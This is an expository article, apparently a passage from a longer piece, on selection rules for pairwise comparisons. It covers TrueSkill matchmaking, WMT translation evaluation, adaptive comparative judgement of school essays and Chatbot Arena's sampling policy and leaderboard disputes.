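Match quality and information gain favor the same pairs if every player has the same σ, because c is then constant and both fall as the means move apart. The match quality formula is a poor selection rule when some items are better measured than others, for example when new items join an established pool. On Xbox Live, newcomers still get to play because they ask for a game and the system only has to find them an opponent. But if judges were always sent the pair with the highest match quality, they could keep comparing familiar items while new ones went uncompared.

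Match quality worked well for its intended purpose in most modes of Halo 2, a shooting game whose beta test gave Herbrich and colleagues thousands of results. In one-against-one games, TrueSkill and Elo predicted the wrong winner about equally often, 32.4% and 33.2% of the time. The researchers then had each system pick the 20% of games it rated as closest, and tested the other system on those games. Elo got 40.6% of TrueSkill's picks wrong, while TrueSkill got only 30.8% of Elo's wrong, so TrueSkill was evidently better at finding close games.

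### Choosing which translation systems to compare

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) held a yearly contest between translation systems, and human judgements decided the official ranking. In 2013, a judge saw a sentence, a human translation of it, and the translations of five systems picked at random. The judge ranked the five, with ties allowed, and each ranking counted as ten pairwise comparisons. Because the systems were picked at random, judges spent much of their time confirming that strong systems beat weak ones. The organisers needed so many judgements that they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were less consistent than the researchers taking part.

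Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested whether TrueSkill could make do with fewer. They hired no new judges. Their program chose two systems and then looked up a judgement that WMT had already collected for that pair in 2013. For each comparison, it followed these steps:

1. Pick a first system, for example the one with the largest σ.
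2. Give every other system a weight of exp(−|μa − μb|), so that systems with similar ratings get the most weight.
3. Draw the opponent at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. Draw a sentence, and have a judge compare the two systems' translations of it.

If four possible opponents were 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 points away from the first system, their chances of selection would be 47%, 29%, 17% and 6%. The rule therefore selects close pairs more often but still includes some lopsided ones, which protects against early ratings that are wrong.

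The weights replace TrueSkill's own match quality, which had stopped working because of another change. TrueSkill gives recent games more influence, which suits players who improve but not translation systems that stay the same during the contest. To cancel this, Sakaguchi and colleagues stopped widening σ between games and made β grow with the number of judgements. With 6,400 judgements, their formula sets β to 40, while each system starts with a σ of only 0.5. The luck that β represents then outweighs everything else in the match-quality formula, so practically every pair scores close to 1.

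Because the new weights ignore σ, they no longer favour well-measured opponents, and the first step selects the least-known system. These changes remove most of the conflict with information gain. However, such a large β distorts the error bars. Under TrueSkill's update formula, a thousand comparisons would reduce a system's σ only from 0.50 to about 0.49. σ then reflects little more than the number of comparisons, so picking the largest σ amounts to picking the system judges have seen least.

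### Accuracy, labels saved and separation

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared TrueSkill with two other ways of ranking the systems. Expected Wins, WMT's official method at the time, takes the share of comparisons that a system wins against each opponent, ignoring ties, and averages over opponents. A model by Hopkins and May gives every system a bell curve, as TrueSkill does, but with the same width for all. Each method trained on between 400 and 6,400 comparisons and then predicted whether researchers had called a pair a win, a loss or a tie, on a test set of 2,000 comparisons. These are the accuracies when the training data also came only from researchers:

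| Training comparisons | Expected Wins | Hopkins and May | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46.0% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| 800 | 47.5% | 47.3% | 48.8% |
| 1,600 | 48.1% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| 3,200 | 49.2% | 49.4% | 49.7% |
| 6,400 | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The accuracies look poor because none of the methods uses the text of the translations. Each prediction is based only on which two systems produced them, so a method makes the same prediction for a given pair of systems on every sentence. The best possible accuracy under that restriction is 52.5%.

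TrueSkill did about as well with 1,600 comparisons as the other methods did with 3,200. It saved even more comparisons when the training data mixed researchers' judgements with those of paid workers. It reached 49.3% with 1,600 of these mixed comparisons, and the other methods were still below that with 6,400. With the full 6,400 comparisons from researchers, though, its lead shrank to 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, too little to matter.

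TrueSkill did less well on perplexity, which measures how much probability a model gave to the judges' choices. Lower is better, and a model that gives three outcomes equal probability has a perplexity of 3. TrueSkill matched Hopkins and May's model on the mixed data and did worse on the researchers' data. Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that accuracy matters more, which is reasonable if the aim is to rank systems, but perplexity is more relevant for anyone who needs calibrated probabilities.

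The program's choice of comparisons changed as it learned. In the French–English contest, which had 13 systems, the first fifth of its comparisons covered all pairs about equally, while most of the last fifth were between systems next to each other in the ranking.

WMT also needs to know which systems differ reliably. Sakaguchi and colleagues ran TrueSkill 100 times, dropped each system's two highest and two lowest ranks, and grouped systems whose remaining ranges overlapped. For French–English, TrueSkill separated the systems into more groups than the other methods did from the same amount of data. It produced useful groups from 25,000 comparisons, while the official evaluation used about 80,000. However, TrueSkill's ranking seems to have been slightly less detailed, with no more than seven groups compared with the official eight. The order of the systems was the same after 1,000 comparisons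 as after 25,000, so most of the comparisons served to establish which differences were reliable.

A further experiment used TrueSkill's ability to handle games with many players by treating a ranking of several translations as one game. With 400 games each, five-way rankings led to an accuracy of 49.2% and pairs to 47.9%. But each five-way ranking contains ten pairwise comparisons. When Sakaguchi and colleagues held the number of comparisons at 400, which takes only 40 five-way rankings, accuracy with five-way rankings dropped to 45.9%, below the 47.9% for pairs. Comparisons from the same ranking provide overlapping information, so counting them overstates how much data the rankings contain.

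### The model or the selection?

TrueSkill used a different model from the other two methods to turn comparisons into ratings, and it was the only one that selected its training data rather than receiving random samples. The experiment would have needed at least one more condition, with TrueSkill trained on randomly chosen pairs, to show how much of the gain came from selection.

Later WMT data partly show how much of TrueSkill's lead came from how it selected comparisons. In 2014 the organisers again picked systems at random and fitted all three methods to the same judgements. Average accuracy was 48.0% for Expected Wins, 48.1% for Hopkins and May's model and 48.2% for TrueSkill, so TrueSkill's advantage almost disappeared when selection was the same. But each language pair had at least 20,000 comparisons that year, and in the 2013 replay the methods had already nearly converged at 6,400.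 Fitting all three to the same few hundred comparisons would settle the matter, because TrueSkill had led by about two points with that little data. Selection probably accounts for a good part of that lead, since TrueSkill's model adds little when the data are the same, but nobody in this line of work measured it.

WMT used TrueSkill's model for its official rankings from 2014 to 2016, but not its rule for selecting comparisons. Judges still ranked five translations from randomly chosen systems. The number of comparisons per system fell from about 6,370 in 2013 to 2,990 in 2014, and the organisers stopped using paid workers for the ranking. The new model may have contributed to that drop, which can't be evidence for choosing pairs adaptively. In 2016, 150 annotators still spent a total of 939 hours on the work, according to WMT's summary of the contest.

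### WMT's move to direct scores

In 2016 the organisers also tried direct assessment, in which a person sees one system's translation next to a human one and rates from 0 to 100 how well it expresses the same meaning. It became WMT's standard method in 2017. Direct assessment doesn't require choosing pairs to compare, so WMT stopped using TrueSkill.

The reasons were mostly practical. *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016), a presentation of the trial, reported correlations of 0.92 to 0.997 between the two methods' scores across seven language pairs. Ranking took about 500 minutes of work per system, while the 500 direct ratings a system might need would take about 150 minutes. Allowing for systems that needed more ratings, Graham estimated that direct assessment would halve annotation time. Raters also didn't have to understand the source language, so WMT could hire crowd workers to rate all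 translations into English and leave researchers with the languages for which it couldn't find enough workers.

However, Graham called the comparison of the two methods "unfair". If several systems had produced the same translation, WMT showed it to the judge once and counted the result for all of them. This raised the 2016 total from about 325,000 comparisons to 569,000. Direct assessment did not have this advantage in the trial, yet it found almost as many significant differences between systems. But WMT threw out about half of the crowd workers' ratings of meaning because the workers had failed a quality check, which required them to give reliably lower scores to translations that the organisers had deliberately damaged.

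This history doesn't show that TrueSkill failed. WMT wanted to rank around ten systems per language pair, each with thousands of translations, and averaging many quick scores works well for that. A reward model has to distinguish individual responses, and a single score from 0 to 100 may be much noisier than an average.

### Matchmaking against information gain

In *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing and Information Gain*, Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020) made the comparison that the translation study lacked. They tested several rules for selecting pairs, including TrueSkill's matchmaking, and computed the final ratings the same way for each, so any difference in accuracy came from the choice of pairs.

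The ASAP method represents each item's estimated score as a bell curve, as TrueSkill does. Before choosing pairs, it re-estimates all the curves from all the comparisons so far, instead of processing each comparison only once. It then computes the expected information gain of each candidate pair, as Glickman and Jensen did. ASAP skips most pairs whose winner is obvious, which cuts the computation by up to 80%.

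ASAP then picks a batch of pairs. In a graph like Glickman and Jensen's, it gives each line between two items a weight of one divided by the pair's expected gain. The batch is the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of lines with the lowest total weight that connects all the items. For 20 items, it contains 19 pairs. Every item appears at least once, but unlike in a tournament round, an item can appear several times. Batches improved accuracy as well as speed. When ASAP instead took the single most informative pair each time, it compared some items far more often than others, and its results got worse relative to the batch version as comparisons accumulated.

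The simulations used 20 items with true scores drawn at random from a range of 0 to 20, 0 to 5 or 0 to 1. With the simulated judges' noise, the better item of an average pair wins nearly every time in the widest range, about 88% of the time in the middle range and about 59% in the narrowest. Each rule ran 100 times at each setting, with budgets from 190 comparisons (one for every possible pair) to 15 times as many.

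TrueSkill matchmaking estimated the scores well in the widest range but was among the worst methods in the narrowest. This is consistent with its match quality formula, which favors even games. When scores are far apart, most possible comparisons are lopsided, so favoring even games avoids the main source of wasted comparisons. When scores are close, few pairs are lopsided, and the main decision is which items need more data. Match quality then favors items that already have more data. ASAP had the smallest errors in all three ranges, and in the narrowest it compared all pairs about equally often.

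Methods based on information gain estimated the scores more accurately, but they had no clear lead over simpler methods such as Swiss pairing in putting the items in the right order, although ASAP still ordered them best in the narrow and middle ranges. A reward model needs accurate scores as well as the right order, because the size of the score differences determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards one response over another.

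Mikhailiuk and colleagues also simulated judges from two sets of real human comparisons, one of images and one of videos with various distortions. ASAP again did best on the images, and TrueSkill matchmaking did about as well as the next-best methods. On the first two videos, matchmaking did substantially worse than on the images. Mikhailiuk and colleagues describe this matchmaking only as pairing items of similar skill, so the results may not apply to Sakaguchi and colleagues' rule, which starts from the least certain system.

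The quantified savings are relative to Hybrid-MST, an earlier method that also uses information gain and spanning trees. Both methods had to reach a typical error of 0.15 in the scores, with five seconds allowed for each comparison.

| Items | ASAP | Hybrid-MST | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes | 120 minutes | 67% |
| 200 | 7,065 comparisons (9.8 hours) | 10,550 comparisons (14.6 hours) | 33% |

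These figures don't show how many labels ASAP would save compared with TrueSkill matchmaking, or with random pairs, which were not among the methods tested. Even the more efficient 200-item run placed each item in about 70 comparisons, whereas a response in a typical reward-model dataset appears in only one.

A simplified version of ASAP uses the same expected gain but, like TrueSkill, updates only the curves of the two items just compared. In the simulations it was only modestly better than Hybrid-MST, and on the images it was about level with TrueSkill matchmaking. Information gain clearly beat matchmaking on those images only when ASAP re-estimated every curve from all the data, which suggests that a better selection rule helps little if the uncertainty estimates it uses are inaccurate.

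## Adaptive pairing of school essays

Schools and exam boards also rate students' work from comparisons. In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners pick the better of two pieces, and software turns their choices into Bradley–Terry ratings. Adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) pairs pieces of similar estimated quality. It became known for very high reliability from few judgements, but researchers later found that adaptive pairing inflates the statistic used to measure that reliability.

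### How the software chose pairs

A research project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) between 2004 and 2010, drawing on ideas from the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of design and technology work. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round and used Swiss pairing up to the fourth. After that, it refitted the ratings every round and looked for pairs about 0.67 apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, where the better portfolio should win about two times in three. Judges found such pairs acceptable, and each comparison still gave about 90% as much information as one at even odds.

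The judges made 3,416 comparisons, which covered less than 6% of the possible pairs. Pollitt argued that so few could be enough because many comparisons are redundant. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, comparing A with D would add little information. He also pointed to computerised tests that choose each question to suit the student's estimated ability. Some of these had matched the accuracy of ordinary tests with half as many questions or fewer, and he expected similar savings from ACJ.

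### Scale separation reliability

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences in quality. ACJ software estimates it with a statistic called scale separation reliability (SSR):

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD².

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated ratings, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the portfolio trial the SD was almost 3 and the typical standard error was 0.67, which gave an SSR of 0.95. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) says that researchers usually accept an SSR above 0.7 and regard 0.9 as very high. Pollitt wrote in *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012) that ACJ could generate "extremely reliable results".

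SSR only estimates reliability. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) defines true reliability as the squared correlation between the true and estimated ratings. Researchers can calculate this only in simulations, where they set the true ratings themselves. Both parts of the SSR formula come from the fitted ratings, so if something spreads the ratings out without enlarging the standard errors to match, SSR rises even though nobody has learned more about the work.

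### High reliability from coin flips

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can inflate scale separation reliability (SSR). They obtained SSR values above 0.8 from random data, for which the true reliability is zero.

With random pairs, SSR would have been close to the truth. Suppose each essay appears in 20 comparisons and the judges decide by coin flip. Each rating then has a standard error of about 0.45, and the ratings differ by about the same amount by chance. SD² and MSE are therefore nearly equal, and SSR is close to zero. For SSR to reach 0.8, the standard deviation of the ratings would have to be more than twice their standard error.

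An example with four essays shows how adaptive pairing makes coin-flip results look consistent. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. The second round pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, so A meets C and B meets D. The four results would contradict one another only if they formed a cycle. In one possible cycle, A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A, but C has already beaten D. The cycle in the other direction would need B to have beaten A. Some order of the four essays therefore fits all the results, whatever happens in the second round.

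Now suppose the organisers choose the pairs A–C and B–D before the first round. The coins can fall in 16 equally likely ways, two of which form a cycle.

| Outcome | Second-round pairs fixed in advance | Winners meet winners |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory cycle: every essay wins once | 1 in 8 | Never |
| Two essays win twice, two lose twice | 1 in 8 | Never |
| One wins twice, one loses twice, two win once | 6 in 8 | Always |

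When the results form a cycle, the Bradley–Terry model correctly gives all four essays the same rating. Adaptive pairing rules out such a cycle, so coin-flip results look more consistent than they are.

Over more rounds, cycles can occur under adaptive pairing too, but another effect also spreads the ratings out. With coin-flip judges, the number of wins an essay gets follows the same distribution under either kind of pairing, but its rating also depends on its opponents. An essay that wins 15 of 20 comparisons gets a rating about 1.1 above its typical opponent's. With random pairs, that opponent has an average rating, 0, so the essay's rating is about 1.1. With adaptive pairs, its opponents have mostly been lucky too. If their ratings average 1, the essay's rating is about 2.1, which then raises the rating of any essay that beats it. The same process pushes unlucky essays down.

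### The test with real essays

Pollitt objected that such simulations did not represent real judging. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) therefore looked for the same inflation in real judgements of 150 essays from the GCSE, the exam that students in England take at 16. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes the essays as diary entries or blog posts of around 500 words on the theme "…and it made me change my mind".

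Examiners judged the essays in three exercises, which produced three reliability figures:

| Exercise | Judges | Judgements per essay | Reliability | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 essays, adaptive pairs | 18 | 14.4 | 0.97 | SSR from the adaptive session's own results |
| 20 of the essays, all-play-all | 17 of the same judges | 17 | 0.82 | Reliability of the adaptive session after a correction for its stretched scale |
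| 150 essays, random pairs | 16 others | 13.3 | 0.70 | SSR from the random session's own results |

The all-play-all exercise provides a check because its pairs did not depend on earlier results. Comparing each of the 20 essays with nearly all the others showed how far apart they were, and so how much the adaptive session had exaggerated the differences. Bramley and Vitello later revised the lower two figures to 0.84 and 0.72.

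The spread of the ratings shows the exaggeration more directly. In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn report a standard deviation of 4.65 for the adaptive session, 1.77 for the random one, and 1.52 when they pooled the judgements from all three exercises. An essay with 14.4 judgements has a standard error of at least 0.53, even if every comparison is at even odds. If the standard deviation is 1.52, reliability can be at most about 0.88, so a reliability of 0.97 was not achievable with that little data.

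Adaptive pairing still does better after the correction. If 0.82 and 0.70 are both right, random pairing would have needed about 26 judgements per essay to match what the adaptive session achieved with 14.4. But the correction depends on only 20 essays, and the two sessions used different judges.

Vitello and Bramley also compared both sets of ratings with the Principal Examiner's marks for the same essay and for a different one. The ratings from random pairs agreed slightly better with these marks. If the adaptive ratings had really been more reliable, and the two groups of judges had valued the same things, the adaptive ratings should have correlated about 8% more strongly with the marks. With 150 essays, chance could easily hide an advantage of that size. The marks therefore don't support the claim that adaptive pairing improved the ratings, but they don't show that it made them worse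 either.

Kimbell reports a similar result from the International Baccalaureate, where two teams of judges separately ranked the same essays using ACJ. SSR was 0.95, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.64. It should have been close to 0.95 if SSR was accurate and both teams judged by the same standard. In two mathematics studies with the same software, SSR was about 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, so SSR is not always inflated by much.

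Kinnear and colleagues found the same pattern when they collected data from 101 judging sessions. All 19 adaptive sessions had fewer than 52 comparisons per item, and their average SSR was 0.92. The 32 sessions of similar size known to be non-adaptive averaged 0.85. The sessions also differed in subject and judges, so this gap doesn't measure how much adaptive pairing inflates SSR.

### Pairing less closely

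The company behind the software responded by making it less adaptive. Its researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, simulated sessions with 100 items and found that scale separation reliability (SSR) was inflated mainly in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended raising the minimum gap between paired items from 0.67 to between 1.5 and 2.5. They also advised against trusting SSR before round 15 with a minimum gap of 1.5, or before round 12 with a minimum gap of 2.5.

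Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 and at least 15 rounds seemed sensible. He also asked, "is adaptivity worth it?", since random pairs would give a secure result with somewhat more judging.

The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough answer. The table is based on the assumptions that the true ratings have a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considered realistic, and that the software can already measure how far apart two items' ratings are.

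| Distance between paired items | Information per comparison | Rounds needed for a reliability of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 0.67 | 0.22 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 15 |
| Random pairs | 0.12 on average | 21 |
| 2.5 | 0.07 | 32 |

The 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5 match Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulation, which also reached 0.89 in round 15. On these numbers, the original rule could have halved the number of judgements, as Pollitt hoped, while the revised rule saves a little under 30%. A gap of 2.5 is worse than choosing pairs at random. Real savings would be smaller, because the early rounds rely on poor estimates of the distances.

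Adaptive pairing, like TrueSkill matchmaking, helps more when items differ more widely. Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that it could reach a given true reliability ten rounds sooner when judges discriminated very well. But the essay study's adaptive session roughly tripled the apparent spread, so a wide spread in an adaptive session is not good evidence of these conditions.

RM Education bought the software and built the changes into a product called RM Compare. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* advises users to start with around ten comparisons per item and add more only if SSR is below target, which is 0.8 for important decisions. This advice follows a guideline that Kinnear and colleagues derived from 64 non-adaptive sessions. Ten is also fewer than the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch wanted before anyone trusted SSR, so a session that stops as soon as SSR reaches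 the target could stop while SSR is still inflated.

### Correcting the ratings

Another remedy is to keep the adaptive pairs but change how the software estimates ratings from them. Most software already makes a small adjustment, because an essay that wins every comparison would otherwise get an infinite rating. The usual method treats an essay that won all its comparisons as having won slightly fewer, and one that lost them all as having won slightly more than none. The size of the adjustment depends on the essay's share of wins. Under adaptive pairing, strong and weak essays both face opponents of their own level and win about half the time, so the adjustment hardly affects them.

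Hamilton and Tawn tested an alternative called the α-adjustment. It adds a tiny fictional win in each direction between every two essays, including pairs that no judge has compared. With 150 essays and α set to 0.3, each fictional win counts as 0.002 of a real one. If the ratings put two essays very far apart, the fictional win for the weaker one becomes extremely improbable, and this pulls the ratings back together. These are the standard deviations each method gave for the GCSE essays:

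| Method | Adaptive session | Random session | All judgements pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Usual adjustment | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The α-adjustment removes most of the inflation, but the right strength depends on how adaptive the pairing was. A strength of 0.5 suits the adaptive session but shrinks the random session's ratings too much.

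Hamilton and Tawn's preferred method measures the distortion by simulation. It treats the estimated ratings as true, simulates the whole session many times with the same first round and pairing rule, and re-estimates the ratings each time. If an essay that started at 2.0 comes out at 2.6 on average, the procedure exaggerates its rating by about 0.6, so the corrected rating is 1.4. In simulations with 100 items and 20 rounds of Swiss pairing, this removed nearly all the bias, and the repeated runs also gave error bars. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply the method to the GCSE essays because it requires the exact pairing rule, and the details of the adaptive algorithm were not available.

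### Designs that include distant pairs

Some newer designs choose pairs by how much they would improve the ratings as a whole. A D-optimal design picks the comparisons that make the joint region of uncertainty around all the ratings as small as possible. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* applies this idea to exam scripts and reports that, in simulations, the design found patterns of quality similar to those from judging every possible pair, with far fewer comparisons. Any partial design uses fewer comparisons than judging every pair, so a comparison with random pairs under the same budget would be a harder test.

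pairwiseLLM, a software package for ranking items, mixes several kinds of comparison. It starts by linking all the items in a random chain, so that no group is cut off from the rest. It then selects about a tenth of the items as anchors, from the top, middle and bottom of the current ranking, and updates this selection as the ranking changes. In the first four rounds, 30% of comparisons are between an anchor and another item, 10% between distant items, 10% between moderately separated ones, and half between neighbours. Later the share for neighbours rises to 65%.

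Comparing essays with very different ratings is inefficient if the scale is right, but it can reveal that the scale is wrong. If the ratings give one essay a 99% chance of beating another and it wins only six times out of ten, the scale is clearly too wide. Pairs with similar ratings rarely provide such clear evidence. But once the ranking seems settled, pairwiseLLM makes fewer distant comparisons and skips those where it gives the favourite more than a 90% chance. If the scale is too wide, the skipped comparisons would include many of those best able to reveal it.

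### When the pairing rule can be ignored

The pairing rule distorts the ratings, yet the standard calculation of the ratings takes no account of it. Hamilton and Tawn explain why by splitting the probability of a session's results into two parts:

P(session) = product of P(result | pair, true ratings) × product of P(pair | earlier results).

If the rule uses only earlier results, the second product does not depend on the true ratings, so it cancels out of a Bayesian posterior. Two sessions with the same pairs and the same results therefore lead to the same posterior, even if the pairs were chosen adaptively in one and at random in the other.

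The pairing rule does affect how often each set of results occurs. Bias is an average over all possible sessions, so it depends on the rule, as does the accuracy of SSR. By contrast, Bayesian 95% intervals contain the true rating 95% of the time on average under any rule that uses only the recorded results, provided the true ratings come from the assumed prior and the judges follow the assumed model.

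A Bayesian analysis can't ignore how essays were paired if the pairing rule used relevant information that the analysis leaves out. Suppose an organiser pairs essays that teachers graded similarly, and the analyst never sees the grades. Being paired is then evidence that two essays are close in quality, and an analysis without the grades will tend to exaggerate the difference between them. The same can happen if the analyst deletes a judge's results after they have influenced later pairings.

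The guarantee also fails if the prior is wrong. If judges choose at random, all the true ratings are equal, so an analyst whose prior assumes widely spread ratings will overstate the differences. Adaptive pairing makes this worse because it supplies few comparisons between essays with very different estimated ratings, which would correct the error. A hierarchical model gives some protection because it estimates the spread from the data.

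Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, use a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model for comparative judgement. They prove that under adaptive pairing its estimates converge to the true ratings as the number of comparisons grows without limit, if the software sometimes picks a pair at random. The proof doesn't establish that the error bars are accurate after 10 or 20 judgements per essay.

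Jayasinghe and colleagues also propose replacing SSR with posterior separation reliability, which compares the spread of the Bayesian ratings with their remaining uncertainty. In their simulations, this statistic rose as the rankings became more accurate. One of their selection rules chooses the pair expected to raise it most, and this rule produced the best rankings when judgements were very noisy. In a real session, a high value obtained with this rule would need an independent check, such as a second team of judges.

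## Choosing matchups on public AI leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, the public site where people compare AI models, had collected over 3 million comparisons by May 2025, according to LMArena, the company that grew out of it. A judging session for school essays usually ends after a few thousand. The site, now called Arena, has to choose which two models to show each visitor. Its founders published a selection rule in 2024, but the company's policy for 2026 works differently.

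### From votes to ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers. About 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of 8,000 per model (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

The site originally used Elo ratings, which give recent votes more influence. Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley–Terry ratings fitted to all the votes at once, which makes better use of the data when the models don't change between votes. The fit divides each vote's loss by the probability that the site would choose that pair, so a vote on a pair shown 1% of the time counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair shown 10% of the time.

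This reweighting matters because real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, but A and C are even. No set of ratings fits all three results. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fit puts A about 23 points above B on the chess scale. With ten times as many votes on A against B as on either other pair, the gap is 63 points, and reweighting brings it back to 23. Reweighting also adds noise, because a few votes on rarely shown pairs count heavily. It doesn't by itself remove the inflation that adaptive pairing caused with school essays. That inflation shrinks as votes accumulate, though, and most models on the site have thousands.

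Chiang and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each rating with the sandwich estimator, which remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In that case, no exactly true rating exists, and the interval describes uncertainty about the best-fitting one. In simulations with known ratings, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, regardless of the number of models. This was a fairly easy test of calibration because the simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model.

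Arena converts the intervals into a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. If three models have intervals of 1490–1510, 1485–1505 and 1470–1480, either of the first two could be first or second, and the other is third. But with 50 models, an average of two or three 95% intervals will not contain the model's true rating. Chiang and colleagues therefore also calculated wider intervals that should all contain the true ratings at once.

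### A rule for shrinking the intervals

Chiang and colleagues' selection rule makes a pair more likely to appear if one more vote would do more to narrow its confidence interval:

chance of showing a pair ∝ s/√n − s/√(n + 1).

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and s is the estimated standard deviation of a single vote. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is what it would be after another vote. If s is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the first model wins, then s is 0.5 for an even pair and 0.3 for a pair in which one model wins 90% of the time. With the same number of votes, the lopsided pair is 60% as likely to appear as the even one. The number of votes matters much more. An even pair with 400 votes is about an eighth as likely to appear as one with 100.

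The rule therefore depends on both how closely matched a pair is and how much data it already has, unlike TrueSkill's match quality, which falls when the ratings are uncertain. It also draws pairs at random instead of always taking the top pair, so every pair keeps some chance of appearing, which the reweighting requires.

To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted ratings to 213,576 real votes and used them to simulate new ones. They counted how many votes adaptive and random selection needed for the same precision:

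| What the votes estimate | Precision | Random pairs | Adaptive pairs | Votes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate for each pair | 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Rating for each model | 0.3 (about 52 chess points) | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The saving is large for win rates but small for ratings, probably because the rule treats every pair's win rate as a separate unknown. Under the rule, a vote on A against B does nothing for the estimate of A against C. Ratings combine information from all the pairs, so if a model has few votes against one opponent, its votes against others can compensate. The rule narrows the intervals for individual pairs, even when doing so barely improves the ratings. A rule based on expected information gain for the ratings might save more, but Chiang and colleagues didn't test one.

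### The sampling policy in 2026

In May 2025, Arena gave each model a simple selection weight. A new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, then a weight of 1. The ten highest-rated models had a weight of 3. The April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as showing new or leading models more often, and no longer lists specific weights. A newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform default and allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

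Both versions require every comparison, which the site calls a "battle", to include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles to include two. Up to 80% of battles could therefore include an unreleased model.

Chiang and colleagues' rule sets a probability for each pair of models based on the pair's votes and how close the matchup is. The 2026 policy mostly sets a probability for each model, and doesn't mention closeness or the width of the intervals. Showing new models more often partly serves the same purpose, because they have the fewest votes. Showing leading models more often mainly benefits visitors, who get better answers, even if those models' ratings are already precise.

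This probably reduces the leaderboard's precision only slightly, since the original rule cut the number of votes needed to estimate ratings by only 5%. Choosing pairs carefully also helps little when models are nearly equal. Two models five points apart would need about 19,000 direct votes before the gap reached two standard errors. Those votes are already about as informative as possible, because a vote provides the most information when the odds are even.

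Arena has instead chosen to collect more votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes have counted towards the ratings since May. They were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit to keep the biases from distorting the ratings. It also removes votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

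### Unequal sampling and private tests

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of favouring large companies. They analysed 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

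Singh and colleagues found large differences in how often models appeared. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. These are peaks from a sample of 5,800 battles, not typical rates. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Singh and colleagues said the site did not seem to follow Chiang and colleagues' rule in practice, and asked it to return to that rule.

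LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirmed that the site showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience. It disputed the claim that open models had an 8.8% share, putting the figure at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Including open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

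The other main complaint was that companies could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names and release only the one that scored best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if each score is unbiased.

The size of this overestimate was disputed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent simulation figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulation had used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

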